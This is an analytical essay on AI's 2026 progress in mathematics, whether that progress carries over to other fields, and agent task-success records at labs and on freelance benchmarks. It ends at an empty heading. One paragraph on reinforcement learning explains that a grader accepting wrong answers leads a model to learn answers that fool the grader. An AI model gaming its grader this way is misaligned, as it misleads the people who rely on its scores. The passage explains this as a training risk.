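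On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. VP ≠ VNP means that computing the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined much like the determinant, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Computing the determinant takes only a polynomial number.

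### How many problems did AI try?

The dates above cover only successes. A company that announces ten solutions may have tried 20 problems or 20,000, and the two cases would lead to very different forecasts of what AI will solve next. The table lists attempts where the number of problems tried is public.

| Attempt | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026, open Erdős problems | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
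| Google DeepMind, May 2026, open Erdős problems stated in formal logic | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, major open problems | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| Jenne and colleagues, October 2026, random recent conjectures | 200 | about 105 | 53% |

The problems differ too much in difficulty for these shares to form a trend line. The two DeepMind figures come from Quanta Magazine. The OpenAI figure counts only full solutions, and counting all 372 problems would raise it to 9%. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate.

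The last row shows how much the choice of problems matters. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn, with each later model getting only the conjectures still unsolved. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Of these, 84% passed a check by another copy of the model, but no experts checked them. The median cost was less than $2 per conjecture in each pass.

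Some of the counterexamples were only trivial cases that the conjecture should have excluded, such as a graph with a single point. Many of the other conjectures had probably received little attention, since they had appeared only in the previous few months. AI's high success rate on new conjectures is useful to the people who write them, but it is weak evidence of how well AI would do on problems that experts have worked on for decades.

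### A fixed list of 68 problems

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the problems before anyone knows which ones AI will solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a list. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult, all still open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which counts whether it succeeds or fails. The model has $300 and 72 hours to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

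In September, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, including the failed ones, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them by OpenAI's October release alone. This is remarkably fast for problems chosen for their difficulty, but the rise from 2 to 17 doesn't show how fast AI models are improving, because the 2 is one model's score under a fixed budget, while the 17 counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost. To measure a trend, Epoch AI will have to compare later models under the $300 limit.

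The list has other limits. Lean adds work because it requires proofs of background results that a written paper can cite. The written proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, and its Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Later models may also be trained on the published solutions, though Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training ended. Other such lists are appearing, including *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which gives seven AI configurations the same 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics.

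### One trend or several?

AI clearly moved to harder mathematics in about five years, from word problems to the Riemann hypothesis. But no single quantity in this record doubles at a steady rate. The IMO measures points out of 42, First Proof measures how many of ten lemmas pass refereeing, and each result on a famous open problem is a single event. The amount of human help and computing also varied. Any estimate of a doubling time would depend on a judgment of how much harder the Riemann hypothesis is than an IMO problem, and there is no scale for measuring that.

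A steady improvement in ability could produce a sudden burst of solved problems. Suppose there are 1,000 equally hard open problems, AI has a 0.1% chance of solving each, and its odds rise 20-fold every six months. At first it solves about one problem. After six months it can solve 20, after a year 286, and after 18 months 889. Someone who extrapolated the 20-fold growth of the first six months would predict 400 solutions after a year and 8,000 after 18 months, although only 1,000 problems exist. The number of solved problems follows a logistic curve even though the odds grow exponentially throughout.

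This would explain how AI could start solving famous problems in 2026 without a sharp rise in benchmark scores. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread the burst of solutions over a longer time. When AI has solved most of the problems of one kind, the number of solved problems will grow more slowly even if models keep improving at the same rate.

Mathematicians' use of AI also has a ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August a quarter did, and 6% said that AI had contributed substantially to the research itself. The share acknowledging AI use doubled roughly every month and a half, and two more doublings would bring it to 100%. Some of the rise may reflect mathematicians becoming more willing to admit that they use AI.

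### Forecasts about mathematics

In early 2022, Paul Christiano and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI did win gold by then, so Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is at most 0.71 (lower is better). The result shifts the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of about two, but both would have done much better with a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

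Even this bet had an unclear rule. Christiano wanted to count only an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano argued for his wording in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same event. After the gold medals, traders there were still arguing about how strictly to read that wording.

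In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's models both failed to solve that year's hardest problem. In 2026, AI solved all six problems, a result that *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of predictions, calls decisive.

After the 2025 contest, a forum commenter argued that METR's time horizons had made the gold medal predictable. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. The commenter allowed nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six for the lag between a lab's internal and public models. With a doubling time of three months, the horizon would have reached 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes contestants have per problem on average.

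The result depends on the doubling time, which the commenter had shortened from four months to three because mathematics is easy to check. A doubling time of four months would give a horizon of 95 minutes, which is barely enough, and METR's headline figure of seven months would give only 49. Another commenter started from Google's score on an American olympiad that May and got a prediction of no gold medal. The time per problem also cannot explain why AI solved five problems and failed completely on the sixth. One participant said he had used METR's research to predict the gold medal in advance, which would be better evidence if he had published a probability.

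Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. A comment on the question mentions a best score of 49%. The outcome alone doesn't establish whether the forecasters were too optimistic, because that depends on the probabilities they gave. Errors that Epoch AI later found in the benchmark made the 85% threshold harder to reach than it looked. If all of them had affected the answer key, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%.

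In February, Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* stood at 62% for the 2026 IMO, and one trader remarked that it had been between 60% and 70% for a year. Another trader saw the weak results of the first First Proof round as a reason for doubt, arguing that the hardest IMO problems need the kind of new technique that AI lacks. Models solved all the problems five months later, which gives the 62% forecast a Brier score of 0.14.

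### What mathematicians expect now

Many mathematicians changed their expectations during 2026. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was "no point anymore". Terence Tao, who had been very active on Bloom's website, also stepped back from it, and has since written of "proof indigestion", in which results arrive faster than people can absorb them. Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

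On the day he received a Fields Medal in July, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He feels "quite confident" that AI will very soon be far better than people at the work professional mathematicians do now, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

Others expect AI to complement them. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for the same article were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Yu Deng, another of the year's Fields medallists, expects people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI handles technical details. He says mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger. That may describe how the profession will adapt, but it is hard to prove wrong as a forecast, because mathematicians could call any task AI learns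 to do a technical detail. The interviews also took place before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results.

The two groups disagree most about theory-building, which means inventing the definitions and frameworks that make new questions possible. Several of the mathematicians thought AI would be bad at it. Tsimerman replied that people had said the same about AI doing any mathematics, and then about research mathematics once AI could solve contest problems. Neither side has much data yet. First Proof tests only whether AI can prove statements that people have already chosen, and Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

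## Whether progress in mathematics carries over to other fields

Most of the AI models that solved famous open problems in 2026 are general-purpose. The same models, or closely related ones, also write software, answer chemistry questions and sort email, so researchers can compare how fast AI improves at different kinds of work.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, in fields ranging from contest mathematics to web browsing, using mostly published scores. For each benchmark, METR needed to know how long the tasks take people and how often each model succeeds. Where it had separate scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard tasks, it could fit the same kind of logistic curve as for its own software tasks.

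For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage score. It assumed that the odds of success fall with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks, by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles. A model that scores 35% on ten-minute tasks would then have a 50% time horizon of about five minutes. METR also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. When it tested this method on its own software tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

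Contest mathematics, science questions and programming had similar horizons, between 50 and 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. The doubling time was about three months for mock versions of the AIME and about four months for METR's own software tasks. So mathematics was improving fast, but not exceptionally fast.

Models were much worse at using a computer as a person does, by clicking through programs and websites. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Part of the problem was inaccurate mouse clicks, which occurred in more than 75% of the failures examined in the paper on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read a web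 page's underlying code.

METR also looked at Tesla's self-driving software, which improved far more slowly. METR used owners' records of how far the car drove before a person had to take over, and counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. The horizon doubled about every 20 months. A quantity that doubles every three months grows 100-fold in 20 months. METR noted that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well, and that Waymo, a rival, was probably far ahead.

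METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that even in fields where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. This depends heavily on the doubling time. Growing from two minutes to a 40-hour working week takes about ten doublings, which would take 3.4 years if each took four months, or 17 years if each took 20 months.

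### How reliable the comparison is

The weakest part of the comparison is the estimates of how long the problems take people. For MATH, a collection of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself and got 24 of 28 questions right. For a programming benchmark, he used rough times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own preparation for job interviews. For the AIME, he estimated how contestants should divide their three hours between the questions. METR warns that the trends are fairly sensitive to such choices.

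The shortcut also becomes unreliable when models score very high, because a small difference in score then makes a large difference to the estimated horizon. On METR's assumption, a model that scores 95% on ten-minute tasks has a horizon of five hours and one that scores 97% has a horizon of nine, even though neither was tested on anything longer than ten minutes.

In some fields, longer tasks are not much harder for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but METR did not treat this as a real time horizon because a person can skip to the relevant part of a long video. Price is no better a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's value did not predict whether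 OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Lewis (2026) complains in *General capability* that there is no scale with equal units. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between fields than for a trend within one. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true of computer use, the computer-use horizon could jump from two minutes to half an hour with little real improvement, and the two-year gap would exaggerate how far behind the models were at computer use.

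METR also acknowledges that most of its benchmarks are in fields where AI is relatively good. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. Computer use was the only field with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether weak fields usually catch up or stagnate. This matters a lot for forecasts of full automation, because the date depends on the skills AI learns last.

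### The same fields since 2025

AI has since earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The time horizon for software tasks has grown from under two hours to about a working week.

Scores on science questions have risen too. In a 2025 article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that leading models went from about 75% to 85% in less than a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. METR had already found that the strongest models did almost as well on the test's longer questions as on its shorter ones, so these scores can't be used to estimate a reliable time horizon.

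On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. Over the same months, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%. Progress on the broader exam was therefore at least as fast as on hard mathematics, although many of the exam's questions are mathematical. Both tests use questions with known answers, so the scores show that AI is getting better at answering questions in other fields but don't measure whether it is getting better at making discoveries there.

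Progress in computer use is harder to track because the newest results come from a different test, ShellBench. Researchers from Hugging Face, Red Hat and other organisations created it to give AI agents personal tasks in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases in one task, and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases in another.

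Extending METR's 2025 trend gives a computer-use horizon of about an hour by November 2026. ShellBench scores can't be used to check this without data on how long the tasks take people. The scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. One of Meta's models scored 56% with one program and 38% with another. But the failures on ShellBench look different from those of 2025. Many OSWorld failures involved a missed button, whereas a ShellBench agent that forgets the school run has overlooked a fact.

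Later results from robotaxis cannot extend the driving trend, because METR's data cover only Tesla.

### Tasks that need judgment

Almost all of these benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR also tested models on work that needs judgment and matters for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

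Models made some progress on the first task. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use. Two verbal ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a growth rate or to tell whether the next step will take months or years. Faisal reports that METR has only a few such tasks, and quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying this kind of work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

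Part of the sharp contrast with software may come from who the models are compared with. On its original software tasks, METR compared models with the speed of hired testers, but in the design task the model has to satisfy METR's own researchers, who design AI evaluations professionally. Models would also look weaker at programming if METR compared them with its own engineers, who were much faster than the testers on problems in their own code.

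AI is not always best at the work that is easiest to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication tasks. Code can be tested automatically, unlike memos, but the coding tasks may have been harder.

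### Why checkable answers help

In reinforcement learning, a model might try the same task 16 times while a grader scores each attempt. If all 16 fail, the model has no success to learn from and learns almost nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 16 about 98% of the time. Companies therefore need a very large number of attempts, and tasks that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

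A proof checker or a set of software tests can often score an attempt in seconds or minutes, so a company can score millions of attempts a day. If each score required a month-long laboratory experiment, the company could run many experiments at once, but the model could learn from their results only 12 times a year.

The scores also have to be correct. Suppose a model solves 2% of its tasks and the grader accepts 5% of its wrong answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 49 are wrong but pass. About 71% of the rewards then go to wrong answers, and the model learns to produce answers that fool the grader. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, but a program can pass all its software tests and still contain bugs. For a business plan or a proposed line of research, the grader is usually a person or another AI model, and both make many mistakes.

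Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools slowed down software developers in a controlled trial where many tasks took about that long. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that AI's advantage on automatically scored tasks may partly explain this apparent conflict.

Being able to check answers also helps after training. OpenAI fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried, but this was still a great success because computers or mathematicians can check which proofs are correct. If AI proposed 4,000 treatments for a disease and 6% of them worked, doctors would have to test nearly all of them to find the 240 or so that did.

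It is unclear how much of AI's advantage in mathematics and programming comes from answers being easy to check. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in these two fields, but notes that companies also chose to focus on them, so better training tasks, more money and more staff could have contributed. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, tests popular theories about which tasks AI does well on and finds little support for them in METR's data. According to the post, errors in the scores or human completion times could have hidden a real effect. METR's original tasks were also all scored automatically, so they can't show how well models do on tasks without automatic scoring.

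### Which fields resemble mathematics

Other fields differ from mathematics in how soon feedback arrives, how clearly people can define success, how much data exists and whether the work needs physical experiments. The table gives rough judgments rather than measurements.

| Field | Time until feedback | Clarity of success | Available data | Physical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | Seconds to hours | Exact for a given statement | Many papers, fewer formal proofs | None |
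| Software with tests | Seconds to hours | High, but tests miss some bugs | Huge amounts of public code | None |
| AI research | Hours to weeks | High for a test score, low for a research direction | Many papers, but much is secret | None, but many chips |
| Theoretical physics | Hours for a calculation, often years for a prediction | High for a calculation, lower for a theory | Many papers | To confirm a theory |
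| Laboratory biology | Days to months | High for one measurement, lower for an explanation | Large but noisy | Almost always |
| Drug development | Years | High at the end of a trial | Limited and often private | Always, eventually with patients |
| Management | Months to years | Often disputed | Few comparable cases | None, but real organisations |

By these criteria, AI research and the calculations of theoretical physics are the most likely to soon see AI progress like that in mathematics and software. In biology, AI should do better at analysing existing data than at explaining a poorly studied disease. Progress in management would come late, even though the work needs no laboratory.

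But fields that meet all the criteria can still advance at very different times. Chess and Go both have exact rules, instant results and as many practice games as a computer can play. METR notes that a computer beat the best human players at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016, because Go has so many more possible positions. A forecaster who assumed in 1997 that Go would soon follow chess would have been wrong by almost two decades.

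Driving also meets most of the criteria, since companies can collect huge amounts of data and a crash is an obvious failure. But a self-driving car has to be extremely reliable. If it makes one serious mistake every 1,000 hours, its developers need about 1,000 hours of driving to see one example. Each improvement makes these mistakes rarer, so the most useful feedback takes longer to collect.

### The case for transfer

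The chess programs of the 1990s played at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Today's leading models learn from text about almost every subject, and many of the skills they need for a long proof are useful in other fields. These include breaking a problem into parts, spotting mistakes and remembering obscure results from another field. The unit distance proof, for instance, used algebraic number theory to answer a question in geometry.

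On the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, Fields medallist Tim Gowers said he guessed that a model able to do this "will be capable of doing lots of other things" (Mint's *Why should we care that AI is suddenly insanely good at math?*). His guess is worth taking seriously because he is well placed to judge how much ability the proof took. But he did not say which other things or when AI would do them, and a mathematician has no special knowledge of how hard biology experiments are to run.

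Dario Amodei's "exponential trend" in biology could refer to several quantities, such as AI's scores on biology questions, the number of molecules it designs or the number of treatments that work in patients. The first two could double many times before the third changed much.

A more concrete argument is that companies can run as many AI researchers as their computing power allows. A specialised field may have only a few hundred human experts, while OpenAI used about 10,000 copies of one model for the Navier–Stokes problem. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But the attempts are not independent, because copies of a model share the same blind spots and will all fail if they all lack a necessary idea.

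Generating more ideas also helps less when checking them is slow. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed causes of a disease is correct, and laboratories can test 50 a year. They would need about 20 years, on average, to find a correct one, and a million more proposals of the same quality would not shorten the search. If AI could raise the share of correct proposals to one in 100, the search would take about two years. In fields like this, better judgment about what to test helps much more than additional ideas.

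AI may already have some of that judgment. Every field has many published experiments, and companies can train models to predict their results without waiting for new experiments. This would give biology some of the fast feedback that mathematics has, as long as the models have not already seen those results. Models trained this way would learn most about the kinds of experiments that people have done often.

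### The case against transfer

The main objection is that scientists have to observe nature. The truth of a mathematical statement follows from its assumptions, so in principle a model can reach it by reasoning alone. But if two explanations of a disease fit all the existing data equally well, somebody has to do an experiment to find out which one is right. Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but only where scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power.

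Some observations also take a fixed amount of time. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years. They can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, but first they need evidence that it predicts heart attacks. More intelligence could help them find a better sign or design a shorter trial, but it would not make heart disease develop faster.

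Finally, it is hard to train AI to choose good questions, because a research direction may look like a waste of time for ten years and then turn out to be important. Lee points out that goals in real work often change and that people may disagree even afterwards about whether the work was done well. METR's design task is a small test of this kind of skill, and models are still weak at it but improving.

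These are good reasons to expect the pace of discovery in experimental fields to lag behind mathematics, but AI could still have a substantial effect there. It can analyse data, write software and plan experiments, even if it cannot run them any faster. How much this would speed up a field depends on how much of the field's work consists of these tasks.

### How much a bottleneck slows progress

If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

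1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, half for thinking and half for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, that half takes half a week, so the project finishes about twice as fast, in 50.5 weeks. If thinking takes up 90 of the 100 weeks, the same AI makes the project about nine times as fast, finishing in 10.9 weeks.

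| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | That share 100 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Mathematics is probably near the bottom of the table, because almost all the work is reasoning and writing. A drug that needs two years of design and eight years of trials belongs in the top row. Making the design work 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to about eight.

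The formula also shows how exponential progress in AI can fail to produce exponential progress in a field. Suppose AI speeds up half of the work, and does that half ten times faster each year. The field's overall pace would be 1.8 times the original after one year, 1.98 times after two and 1.998 times after three. People in the field would hardly notice any change after the second year, even though AI was still improving at the same rate.

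Small differences in the estimated share of the work that AI speeds up have a large effect on the overall gain. If AI makes 90% of a project 100 times faster, the whole project goes about nine times faster, but at 95% it goes nearly 17 times faster. For most fields these shares are guesses. They should be measured in elapsed time rather than working hours, because an experiment that runs unattended for a month takes a scientist little effort but can still hold up the project for a month.

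Checking AI's work can also become a bottleneck. If people needed 10 extra weeks to check the AI's work in the project with 90 weeks of thinking, the total would rise from 10.9 weeks to 20.9, and the speedup would fall from ninefold to less than fivefold. Proof checkers remove much of this delay in mathematics, but they cannot help mathematicians understand the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

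The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI could reduce the number of experiments as well as the time spent thinking. The project with 50 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of experiments would go only about twice as fast if AI made the thinking 100 times faster but chose experiments no better than people do. If AI also chose experiments so well that only half as many were necessary, the project would take 25.5 weeks, which is almost four times as fast as before. If only a tenth were necessary, it would take 5.5 weeks, which is 18 times as fast.

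## Evidence from real work, laboratories and roads

Researchers write benchmark tasks to test AI, so rising scores are only indirect evidence that AI is getting better at the jobs people need done. Some companies and research groups now record how well AI does those jobs. METR's newest results suggest that recent models can finish about half of the tasks that take a person a working week. On METR's usual curve, such a model would finish more than four in five three-hour tasks. But in October 2026, coding agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of their roughly three-hour tasks on their own.

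### Task records at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI first published such records in September. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks staff gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

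In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so an agent that fails at most day-long tasks could still meet it.

In November, OpenAI extended the records to October and gave success rates for agents working on their own. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from those rates. It assumes that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and uses the logistic curve that passes through both success rates.

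| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of the benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

Agents did far better at some kinds of work than others. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions, 35% for launching training runs, and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models.

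OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This could bias the trend in either direction. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will delegate more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. They may also come to trust agents with harder tasks, which lowers it.

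Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. Median use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. At that rate, the bill would reach about $780,000 per researcher per day after another year, so growth has to slow soon. Use is also a poor measure of output, because a researcher can run 16 agents at once and throw away most of what they produce.

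People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

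Google published similar task data in October with Gemini 4 Argon. The data cover a single period, so they show how well agents did but not how fast they were improving.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly misleading. He estimates that AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these figures with benchmark-based estimates, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Those estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October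 than the benchmark trend implied.

Part of the gap depends on the rule of thumb. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the gap comes from extrapolating to newer models. These are no doubt better than Mythos Preview, but a conversion fitted to older models may overestimate or underestimate the improvement.

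Differences in who does the work may explain a larger part of the gap. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on problems in their own code than the testers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's time estimates assume its own researchers, who know their code equally well, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam puts this difference in speed at up to tenfold and replies that his gaps are larger. But OpenAI estimated the human times rather than measuring them. If its estimates are closer to what an outside engineer would need, experts' speed explains much less of the gap.

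Staff also give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to remove. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to such tasks. If 15% of requests cannot succeed, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% cannot succeed, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for bad requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and says his conclusions hardly change. For a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over, the unadjusted figure may be more useful, since its own staff will also write unclear requests.

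Naam's claim about slow growth is the weakest part of his argument. It rests on only four months of data, and small changes in success rates have a large effect on the 80% horizon. If OpenAI's agents had succeeded at 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the calculation in the table would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16, and a doubling time since March of under five months instead of about 19. The 50% horizon would change only from 2.2 hours to 2.8. OpenAI also updated its method between the two posts, so their results can't simply be treated as one series.

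His claim that AI handles much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks is far stronger. The 50% horizon on METR's new tasks was a working week, and even the 50% horizon at OpenAI was about 18 times shorter. That gap would close only if experts' speed were at the top of METR's range.

Tests of longer research projects support the same conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, but their best method achieved only 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique did.

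METR compared the cost of progress by people and by AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It then let AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models achieved no speedup. The best agents matched people's improvement per dollar up to a budget no higher than $3,300, beyond which people were cheaper. METR did not test the stronger models released since, or people working with AI.

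### Freelance projects

Results on the Remote Labor Index are very different. The index is a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created it from the work of 358 freelancers, whose projects were worth an average of $600. People compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

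When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) still described the best result as having "barely moved". The highest score until then was 4.17%. Extrapolating the growth of those first six months would have given a forecast of about 8% for November.

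Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1% by July. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026. The same table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so the rise is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from better software around the models. The researchers who run the index now let models operate graphical programs directly, which matters for work such as 3D design.

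The score has grown more than 16-fold in 13 months, a doubling time of a little over three months, but it can double only once more before it reaches 100%.

The index relies on human judges. When the researchers tried AI judges instead, they ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are bad at using that kind of software. A company that relied on AI to check such work would overestimate how much of it AI can do.

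### Epoch AI's own work

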